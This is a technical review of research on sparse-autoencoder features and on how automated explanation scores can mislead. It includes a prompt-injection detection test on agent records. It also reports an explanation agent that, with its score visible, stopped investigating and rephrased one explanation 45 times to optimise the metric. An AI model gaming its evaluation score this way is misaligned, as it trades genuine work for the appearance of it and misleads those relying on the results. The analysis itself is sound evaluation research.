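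Mean-Chunk had the highest steering score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but they kept each feature's best result from at least five steering strengths. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output. To show that the model relies on it, researchers would have to remove the feature while the model processes ordinary text and check whether its output strays from the subject.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* has a test closer to actual use. Its SAE gives each feature j a state h that fades at a learned rate λ:

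hⱼ(t) = λⱼ · hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) · aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the feature's new activation at token t. λ rises towards 1 if carrying a feature forward helps reconstruct later tokens, so nobody has to decide in advance which features should last. The researchers had Gemma 2 2B read records of an AI agent's work, some containing malicious instructions planted in a web page or email, and asked it whether such instructions were present. Pushing along the directions of the slowest 1% of features shifted the answer more than pushing along directions from other SAEs, at every distance tested up to 350 tokens. A classifier had selected the features for this task, so the test shows that slow features can affect a judgement about earlier text, but not that the model normally depends on them.

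### What averaging loses

Der and colleagues measured the loss of token-level detail. Their turn-averaged SAE had an error of 1.799 on single tokens, on a scale where always outputting zero scores 1. They also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick a text out of ten using only descriptions of the features active on that text. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with token-level features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones.

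In a nested version, half of the features reconstruct the average and all of them together reconstruct each token. This version lowered the token error to 0.167, almost as low as the ordinary SAE's 0.162, but its features described turns less completely than the ordinary SAE's did.

The Temporal SAE largely avoids the problem because it still has to reconstruct every token, and it does so about as well as an ordinary SAE. Wang and colleagues don't test for the problem. They report that Mean-Chunk reaches 93.8% of perfect reconstruction, but its target is the chunk's average, which has already lost most of the detail.

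*Crosscoding Through Time* introduces a design that learns features across several token positions, and reports similarly mixed results. The design performed best on two of four real-world tasks, more than any other architecture.

### Judges with a preference

Whether token-level or chunk-level features score higher can depend on how a language model is told to describe them. In a separate comparison of explanations, Wang and colleagues used the same prompt for all five SAEs, telling the model to look for a "topic, domain, style, intent, or discourse function" and adding "Do not search for a trigger token". This ruled out the correct explanation for any feature that responds to a single word, so the lower scores of token-level SAEs in that comparison are poor evidence about their features. The census is fairer because its judge could choose a surface rule.

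Der and colleagues had Claude compare lists of feature descriptions with a summary of the turn and pick the list that covered it more completely. Claude picked the list from turn-averaged features in 87.9% of comparisons. The summary had 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent, and the prompt for writing it discouraged quoting the text, so a feature for a particular word had little to match.

The researchers also tested how much the result depended on the judge. In one check with Claude Sonnet as the judge, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons, but only 49.1% when the researchers supplied the first words of its answer. With the smaller Claude Haiku, the same change raised the figure from 62.7% to 82.7%. Turn-averaged features also scored higher on a measure based on text embeddings, 0.663 to 0.617, though this measure used the same summaries.

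Token-by-token scoring, by contrast, gives fast features higher scores than slow ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* used OpenAI's method to explain and score its features on Gemma, and fast features scored 0.89 while slow ones scored 0.79. Yet a classifier could predict the subject of a passage from the slowest features nearly as well as from features chosen using the subject labels.

The slow features also received new activation unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions. An explainer given passages with the active tokens marked would find the marks on commas and "and", and might well describe a feature that represents a passage's subject as a feature for punctuation.

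## An experiment in which experts' explanations scored worst

An explanation scores well only if the scorer can apply it. Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026), in the blog post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, compared explanations from EleutherAI's delphi library, an agent they built to test its own guesses, and human interpretability experts. The experts could use all of Neuronpedia's tools, including steering, but their explanations scored worst by a wide margin.

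### Nineteen faulty explanations out of fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B by hand against five criteria. An explanation had to account for most of the feature's activations, take at most two short sentences, hold up against edge cases, have a clear scope, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed.

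| Fault | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow ("sensitivity") | 7 | Long lists of tokens that miss a paragraph-break pattern |
| Describes the input when the feature's role is in the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words to do with applications |
| Wrong | 2 | "short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, for times in event announcements |

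Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a property of the feature, but here it refers to a fault in the explanation. The second wrong explanation most clearly confuses a word with a subject. Delphi gave the preposition "on" as the trigger, but the feature responds to nouns about television, presumably in phrases like "on TV".

The 38% failure rate depends partly on the criteria. Delphi's explainer isn't given the tokens a feature promotes, so it could describe an output role only by luck. Without the seven failures to describe an output role, the rate would be 24%. The sample is also small, so the 38% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

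### An agent with tools for testing

The agent runs on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads examples from the whole range of activations and forms a hypothesis. To test it, the agent can write new texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and edge cases meant to disprove the hypothesis. For a feature that seemed to respond to recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. This is half of a reword test, and the matched pairs can supply the other half.

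The agent can also look up the tokens a feature promotes, steer the model with the feature, and score a draft explanation before revising it. This costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. EleutherAI estimated that its own pipeline would cost less than one cent per feature, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On some features where delphi had failed, the agent did better. It found the television nouns and the paragraph breaks, for instance. Over the 27 features that all three methods explained, though, it had no advantage:

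| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's opening summary lists scores of 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages. The experts' average is 67.6%.

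### "So far" and the applications feature

Delphi's explanation of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature "activates on 'so' or 'thus' as part of 'so far' or 'thus far'", and also on "to" in "to date". Their explanation scored 59%.

The fuller explanation covers every text that the shorter one covers. A careful reader using it would make extra mistakes only on non-activating texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", which are rare, so it should have scored about as well. The 59% must come mostly from how Haiku applied the explanation. Haiku could have scored 59% by rejecting all the non-activating texts and accepting only 18% of the activating ones, since ½ · (0.18 + 1) = 0.59, or by accepting all the activating texts and rejecting only 18% of the others. The second is plausible because the explanation mentions "to", which nearly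 every passage contains.

The phrases the experts found, "so far", "thus far" and "to date", all mean "up to now", so the feature may respond to that meaning. The next step would be to test "until now" and "as yet". Detection gives the experts almost no credit for finding the other phrases. A score of 97.5% means that the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating texts based on "so far" alone, so the other phrases could add at most 2.5 points. The experts might have done better with "expressions meaning 'up to now', such as 'so far'", which is just as complete as their explanation and easier to apply.

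The experts wrote that the applications feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This explanation scored 55%, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. To pick out the activating texts from the experts' explanation, Haiku would have to judge where another model expects a word about applications, whether or not the word follows. Delphi's explanation describes those texts directly but leaves out what the feature does. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are like this one, and that automated methods get all of them wrong.

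### Two readings of the result

The scorer may penalise explanations for including qualifications, even true ones. Over 98% of a feature's activations lie below the strongest ones, and these weaker activations are much noisier. An expert who tries to account for them adds conditions, which make the explanation harder to use as a rule for sorting texts.

The other reading is that many features have no clean explanation, which limits how well any method can score. Parkhamchuk and Payne take their result as weak evidence for this, and suggest that the quality of the SAE may be the limiting factor. Choosing between the readings is hard in general because, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out, a score based on a one-sentence explanation depends on both the quality of the explanation and the interpretability of the feature.

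The experts' low scores mostly support the first reading. A ceiling would explain why the agent could not beat delphi, but not why the experts scored 16 points below delphi. The experts were nearly level with the others on the embedding score, which depends on similarity of subject and doesn't require a model to apply conditions. This measure is crude, but it suggests that the experts identified the right subjects and lost their points on the sorting tasks.

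A ceiling cannot easily explain the scores for one feature, which the experts described as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Their explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. If each test had 200 items, as the half-point steps in the published scores suggest, a useless explanation would nearly always score between 43% and 57%. Haiku's answers were therefore informative, but mostly reversed. Either the explanation was backwards, which the experts' own manual tests are evidence against, or Haiku and the experts understood "nonstandard" differently.

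Outside work also provides evidence against the ceiling. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a 2026 workshop paper on a similar agent, reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. One feature that had looked opaque turned out to fire on tokens that mark parallels between concepts. Some features that seem to have no explanation may need more than one attempt to explain.

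### Scores by token concentration

Parkhamchuk and Payne also sorted the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The scores below are averages of the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, and "best" uses the highest-scoring method for each feature.

| Token concentration | Features | Best | Human experts | Agent | delphi |
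|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The experts' gap to the best score is widest, at 21.6 points, for the most concentrated features (the top row). This is closer to the opposite of the post's claim that any method serves those features well and that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse. Another method found a clean explanation for the features in the top row, so the experts' style lowered their scores even where the features themselves didn't prevent a high score.

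The fall in the best score from 91.6% to 76.7% fits the idea of a ceiling, but a feature's activation can be spread over many tokens either because it has no pattern or because it responds to one idea in many wordings. If the invented "refund" feature responded equally to twenty ways of describing a repayment, its concentration would be 0.05, which would put it in the bottom row with features that have no pattern. The features with the lowest ceiling may therefore include those that most need an explanation in terms of meaning, though five features are too few to tell.

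### What the comparison leaves open

Haiku wrote the explanations for both automated methods and scored all three sets, so the experts' explanations may have scored worst because Haiku can apply its own phrasing more easily. Rescoring the same 81 explanations with models from other companies would take little compute, and it is worth doing because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline.

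The claim that the experts' explanations are better also needs independent support. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the five criteria, the experts wrote explanations to satisfy them, and the explanations were then judged better by the same criteria. A fairer test would be to show people the explanations without saying who wrote them, and ask them to use the explanations to sort new texts. If people did well with the "so far" explanation where Haiku did badly, the problem would be the scorer. If they struggled too, the explanation would be hard to use, even if it were true.

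The demand for edge cases and output effects is a more likely cause of the low scores than human authorship. OpenAI found in 2023 that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and EleutherAI later found that the two wrote similar ones. A small test on image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), shows that people can identify a concept and still score poorly. Most users correctly named "branches" and "water" as the concepts behind two features, much as the language model did, but they had more trouble predicting the activations and scored lower.

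### Optimising explanations for the score

The agent could see its score while it worked, and this changed what it did. In one run, it tested four theories over five rounds, then stopped investigating and rephrased the same explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement. Such a gain could be luck, because if 45 equally good phrasings had scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about two points above the average.

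The agent rarely used steering, although Parkhamchuk and Payne had added it to address delphi's most consistent failure, because what the agent learned about a feature's output could not raise a detection or fuzzing score. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then refined it into a worse one. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations moved towards delphi's style because that style scored well. A simple script that tried several styles and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and delphi. The agent's scores correlated with delphi's at 0.81, but some of that will be because the same features are easy for both.

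This changes how to interpret the tie between them, because it shows that the agent learned to write what the scorer could use. An agent working towards a different target might explain features better.

### InterpAgent's seven measures

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports much better results for a similar agent, InterpAgent. One part of the agent finds features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as French from English, and a second part explains them. For each hypothesis about a feature, the second part writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, runs them through the model, and revises the hypothesis based on which measures came out weakest. With GPT-4o mini, this costs about $0.006 per feature.

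Each explanation is ranked on seven measures, and the average rank determines the final order. After up to four revisions, a revised explanation came first for 83.3% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. But the original is ranked against four revised explanations, so if all five were equally good and varied independently, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. If the four revisions were nearly identical, the figure would be closer to 50%.

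Gemini's results look close to an even split among the five explanations. At layer 17, the original came first for 20.5% of features and the four revisions for 24.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 20.0%. With GPT-4o mini at layer 13, the original came first 39.1% of the time, and no revision did so more than 18.1% of the time. Comparing only the original and the last revision would show whether revising helped.

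The measures only partly avoid the scoring problem. Two of them compare the feature's real activations on the matching prompts and the controls, so they don't penalize a qualified explanation as long as the model can write prompts from it. The other five depend on a language model or a text embedding to match the explanation to texts, as in delphi. Steering is optional and doesn't count towards the ranking by default, so this agent has no more reason than the other to describe an output role.

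The fuzzing measure has another flaw. InterpAgent marks one or two random tokens in an activating text, asks whether they caused the activation, and counts every "yes" in the explanation's favour. Random tokens usually aren't the cause, so a precise explanation should lead to mostly "no" answers and a low score.

In one of the paper's own cases, an ordinary explainer had described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text is in informal French. On real activations, two of them separated the prompts strongly (Cohen's d, the difference between the group means in standard deviations, was 2.24 and 2.53), while the original scored 0. French therefore seems to be a real part of the trigger. But another revision with almost the same wording scored −0.72, so scores can vary widely in a test with a dozen prompts on each side.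 All four revisions also kept the part about technology, which could have been tested with prompts in informal French about cooking.

### Agents with other targets

Explanations written by agents can do much better in tests on new text but only slightly better on existing text. *SAGE* compared its explanations with Neuronpedia's on ten random features in each of four layers of Gemma 2 2B. Texts written from the explanations had an average success rate of 0.72 for SAGE and 0.42 for Neuronpedia, while accuracy at predicting activations on existing text was about 0.74 for SAGE and 0.67 for Neuronpedia.

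Its tests also corrected explanations that were too general or too specific. Neuronpedia had described one feature as responding to negative contractions in general, but the feature fired only on "can't", not on "won't" or "don't". Another feature fired on Python's RLock, C++'s mutex and Java's synchronized, but not on "He turned the lock on the door", so it responded to the idea of locking in code rather than the word "lock".

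Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, go further by giving their agent, DAFI, separate scores for what activates a feature, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. The agent can now score higher by describing a feature's output role, so it has a reason to intervene on the model. On 100 features, its output score averaged 66.7%, against 27.8% for the TokenChange method. Of 215 features with good explanations of both input and output, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. One of these responds to tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai.

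DAFI's input score is also better suited to distinguishing features that respond to a word from features that respond to an idea. It combines the share A of matching prompts that activate the feature with the share B of near misses that don't, as 2AB/(A + B), and an explanation passes only if both shares reach 0.8. Suppose the "refund" feature responds to the idea, the explanation is "the word 'refund'", and half of the near misses are paraphrases like "reimbursed". Then A is 1 and B is 0.5, so the explanation fails. If the feature instead responds to the word, the explanation is "getting money back", and the writer uses the word in half of the matching prompts, then A is 0.5 and the explanation also fails. The test still depends on the writer thinking of the paraphrases, and a weak response to "reimbursed" could fall below the activation threshold and be counted as no activation.

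DAFI also revises its explanations against its reported scores, so it could learn to raise those scores without improving the explanations, as the earlier agent did. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the original judge on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output and 80.4% for the connection between input and output. Two researchers rated the connections for 40 features without seeing the scores, and their ratings mostly agreed with the scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison has no such check on its scorer.

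## What the scores measure: audits of test items, pipeline choices and random networks

Tuning explanations to a score, as DAFI and the other agents do, helps only if the score depends on the right things. One way to check is to remove something the score should depend on, such as the explanation or the training of the model under study, but doing so often doesn't lower the score much.

### Answering without the explanation

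In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint from December 2026, Xupeng Chen replaces the scorer with simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. The rules use only the construction of each test item: the positions of its tokens, which tokens are marked, and which passage they belong to.

Most of the audit concerns fuzzing scores that Neuronpedia had stored for an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In each run, a language model received an explanation, 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't, all with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens in each text fit the explanation. In an activating text, the code that prepares the items marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's highest. Non-activating texts have no activations, so the code marks random tokens in them. The number it marks in each is the average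 number of active tokens per activating text, rounded up. That average includes tokens too weakly active to be marked, so non-activating texts usually have more marked tokens than activating ones.

Suppose the invented "refund" feature has an activation of 10 on "refund" and 1 on the word before it in every activating text. Only "refund" passes the 30% threshold, so each activating text has one mark. But two tokens are active, so each non-activating text gets two marks. Rejecting every text with exactly two marks and accepting the rest gives 25 correct answers out of 25, whatever the explanation. Chen shows a real run with this pattern.

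Across 1,001 runs on 500 random features, activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones had 3.6. The counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule had an unfair advantage because Chen supplied n, which a scorer doesn't know. A version without n classifies a text as activating if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. This version scored 0.905, and on 500 held-out features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. In a small sample of 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the rule clearly outperformed the language models only when it used n.

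Neuronpedia kept the models' answers but not which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. The reconstruction looks sound, since a pinned copy of the scoring code produced the same marks on every item and the stored item order in every run. EleutherAI's current delphi code has a similar flaw. Its sampler always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating text. On items Chen built the same way, a rule that rejected every text with a mark there scored 0.978.

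The success of any rule that uses only the marks has an upper limit:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on the two kinds of text. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. One possible remedy is to make the distributions identical, because by this formula no such rule could then score above 0.5.

### Position and passage

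Neuronpedia's stored snippets for this SAE are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating examples. A simulator that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. In fuzzing, accepting a text whenever its middle token is marked scores 0.979. Part of that score arises because the code resets its random seed and so tends to mark non-activating texts in the same places. The rule would score 0.880 with freshly drawn positions.

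OpenAI's simulation sets have a different cue. They mix top-activating passages with random ones, so simply knowing how active each passage is overall is worth a good deal. Chen splits the simulation score r into two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

The first part measures how well the predictions follow the activations within each passage, and the second measures how well the passage averages match. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, η̂² is the same share for the predictions, and r_w and r_b are the correlations within and between passages. Predictions that are constant within each passage score zero on the first part, so they can score at most η overall. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, η averaged 0.288, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4 scored using the explanations. Predicting 1 for the first five passages in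 each file, which are the top-activating ones, scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see the file order, so it can't have used this particular shortcut.

Credit for passage averages may be deserved, because an explanation that correctly describes the top passages will earn it. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether a scorer finds the right tokens or only the right passages, but it would not separate form from meaning.

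### Removing the cues

A test can contain a shortcut that language models don't use. Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length and reran the test. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main models behind the stored scores, fell by only 0.001. The score gap between a larger and a smaller SAE for Gemma 2 9B changed by 0.004. Neither version of the test reproduced the small advantage that EleutherAI had reported for the larger SAE.

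Llama's errors help to explain this. It rejected 97.3% of the non-activating texts with the original marks and 97.4% with the matched marks. Its balanced accuracy in this rerun was 0.861, so it must have accepted only about 75% of the activating texts. The non-activating texts were apparently so unlike the explanations that Llama could reject them without using the marks. A scorer might rely more on a shortcut such as the marks if the non-activating texts were closer to the explanations, so the result may not hold on harder tests.

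The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position cue. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, while Llama accepted the same texts 4 points less often. Neither model seemed to count marks.

For simulation, Chen cut new 64-token windows from web text at random offsets, so the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added windows of random text. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled between features. The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So a simulation score can depend on the explanation when the test items are clean.

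Jev had scored higher, 0.478, on Neuronpedia's centred snippets. A follow-up experiment found that the difference came from the snippets' shorter length, which raised the score by 0.084. Centring lowered it by 0.006. A score on such snippets is not very informative by itself, because always predicting the middle token does better than Jev with an explanation.

Chen did not find that the position cue changes which features rank highest. Jev's ranking of the features on the snippets agreed more closely with its ranking on the clean windows (a rank correlation of 0.732) than with a ranking by how well the middle-token rule does (0.512). The test had little power, though. It reported no harm in any of 200 trials in which Chen planted a position cue in the texts of half the features. The planted cue raised the scores but barely changed their order, so there was little harm to find. It remains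 unknown how well the test would detect a real reordering.

The paper recommends four checks for anyone who publishes such scores:

- Report the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, on the same items.
- Cut the test windows at random offsets, and include the beginning-of-text marker when computing activations. Without the marker, recomputed activations barely matched Neuronpedia's (a median correlation of 0.082, against 0.978 with it).
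- Draw the marks on non-activating texts from the same distribution as those on activating texts.
- Report the within-passage part of a simulation score.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best of these rules and the score of a shuffled explanation doesn't. That is a reasonable minimum, but a shuffled explanation nearly always names the wrong subject. If the "refund" feature responds to the idea of a refund, the explanation "the word 'refund'" could still easily pass, because a shuffled explanation such as "third-person pronouns" would score much worse.

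### How much the pipeline matters

Even a score that depends on the explanation can be too erratic to use. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much a feature's score changes when one part of the pipeline changes. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They varied the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation, but used Gemini Flash for all the scoring.

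Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score across conditions. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 within each feature, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The paper follows the convention that an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one under 0.5 is poor. Estimates can be slightly negative when a feature's scores on two runs are no more alike than those of two different features.

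| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

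The last row is effectively a reword test for explanations instead of texts. A feature explained as "getting money back" should keep roughly the same score if the explanation changes to "receiving a repayment". Simulation and detection mostly pass, but fuzzing fails. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to an explanation's wording and not to its content.

That conclusion may be right, but the ICC alone doesn't establish it. The confidence interval for fuzzing on Pythia runs from 0.03 to 0.50, and the ICC also falls when features have similar scores. For example, if rewording moves each score by 0.1, the ICC is 0.8 when features differ by 0.2, but 0.2 when they differ by only 0.05. The average size of the change in each score would show whether the conclusion is right.

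Passing the test shows only that simulation and detection respond to what an explanation says, which is necessary but not sufficient for measuring whether it is true. Suppose a feature responds to the idea of a refund, but its explanation is "the word 'refund'". Changing the explanation to "the term 'refund'" would leave the score just as stable, even though both versions are wrong.

More worryingly, a feature's simulation score on one draw of examples barely predicts its score on the next, even when both draws come from the same text collection. The ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who picks the best-explained features for steering or for a circuit could therefore get a mostly different list by running the pipeline again. This instability is not visible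 in average scores, which stay fairly steady. Across the four text collections, the mean detection score for Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688.

Some of this instability probably comes from the explanations, since each new draw gives the explainer different examples. Chen kept the explanations fixed, split the test texts in half, and estimated that two sets of Jev's simulation scores could still reach a rank correlation of about 0.9 despite noise. The two studies used different models and scorers, but together they suggest that much of the variation comes from changing the few examples the explainer sees.

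Together, the four pipeline choices accounted for more of the variation than SAE architecture did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% and architecture for under 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets four sources of variation against one, and because one of the four text collections was computer code, where a feature that rarely fires may reasonably get a different score. But two general web collections, the Pile and C4, also produced different top-ten lists, which specialised features can't easily explain.

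Architecture's small share could also mean that the three architectures tested are about equally interpretable. The finding is still a problem for papers that compare SAEs using a single draw of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting an ICC or the overlap between top lists. They present this only as a test of reliability. Chen notes that such a test can't detect a shortcut present in every version of a pipeline, because the shortcut adds no variation.

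### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In one kind of copy, every weight was random, including the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. Another kept the trained embeddings, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. The researchers explained and scored 100 features per SAE with EleutherAI's pipeline.

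For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained version. Random copies of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than their trained versions. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automatic scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can produce explainable features because it still treats each token consistently. The token "papers" enters as the same vector every time. Suppose a layer's input x is a combination of a few directions from a larger set D, with strengths z that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

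x = D·z + noise

W·x = (W·D)·z + W·noise

The result is still a combination of a few directions with the same strengths, but the directions are different. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that the nonlinear parts of a random network may preserve this structure or even sharpen it. An SAE can then recover a feature for "papers", and an explainer can describe it correctly. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to near chance.

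Such features are lexical, and the explanations in the paper's appendix show what an explainer makes of them:

| Network | Active token in the printed examples | Explanation, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from before training | "papers" | the word "papers", in contexts about written documents |
| Weights from before training | "trainers" | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
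| All weights random | "Stark" | individuals or entities with authority over something |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | "small" | adjectives describing size |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | "tasks" | tasks, responsibilities or jobs |

The "Stark" examples mention a concert in Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and the film character Tony Stark, which share only the letters. The network has learned nothing about authority or anything else, so the explanation must be too abstract. The explanation "Adjectives describing size" is less certain to be wrong, because trained embeddings may place "small" near "tiny". The explainer also saw more examples than the three printed for each feature, and some of the others may have contained different tokens.

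A fully random network therefore provides features that can't follow a learned idea, which are missing elsewhere. Researchers could estimate how readily an explainer over-generalises by counting how often it names an idea for such features. Heap and colleagues did not make this count.

They looked for a measure that separates trained from random networks. The measure is an entropy, like the nonlocality of Lin and colleagues, but here p(t) is the share of a feature's total activation, in its top examples, that falls on token t, so a feature that fires on a single word has low entropy. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it tended to stay low. Entropy alone isn't enough, because the control features had high entropy but no pattern. A group of features with both high entropy and high scores distinguished the trained model. In the random networks,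 features that fired on many tokens tended to get low scores.

A high score on both suggests that the network has learned something, but not necessarily a meaning. One published feature of this kind, from layer 16 of the trained model, responds to numbers used as identifiers and scored 0.957. Another, from layer 20, responds to pieces of personal names and scored 0.900. Both features fire on many tokens, yet a description of the tokens' surface form fits them well.

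Low entropy doesn't rule out a meaning either. Heap and colleagues calculate it from the strongest examples, which may all contain "refund" even when the feature responds to the idea of a refund rather than the word. Calculating it over the whole range of activations would help distinguish the two. They call their analysis preliminary and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Random directions in a trained network

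Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random. Most of their results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first version froze the decoder, so each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with the starting value at or above 0.8. The third froze the encoder, so the direction that determines when a feature fires stayed random, and training could adjust only the firing threshold and the decoder.

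For each of 200 features per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 top examples and then sorted 50 activating and 50 random texts. The paper summarises the scores as 0.87 for its baselines and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The version with limited movement scored 0.88. The descriptions included "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", but the researchers picked these from the highest-scoring features.

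These baselines are less random than they sound. Explanations of activating texts depend on the encoder, which is trained in the first two versions and can learn when each feature should fire. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction also leaves a lot of room for training, because a direction of length 1 can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so training can still bring a feature much closer to a meaningful direction than chance would.

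The frozen encoder is the fairest control for explanations of activating texts, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Even that share is reason for caution, and it fits with the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. But it doesn't support the claim that random features are as interpretable as trained ones.

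The baselines also came close on other tests, including one that edits facts by changing features (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues therefore describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. Unlike a random network, Gemma has been trained, and a random or nearly random direction may pick up some of what it has learned. An abstract description of such a feature could be accurate, so these results are weaker evidence about over-abstract explanations than the "Stark" example is.

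The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare idea may have no feature of its own, and a better explainer or score won't reveal it.

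### Scoring features without explanations

All of these audits concern scores that depend on a written explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose omit the explanation to measure the feature rather than the explainer. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell its activating examples from other texts, even if the person can't say what the examples have in common.

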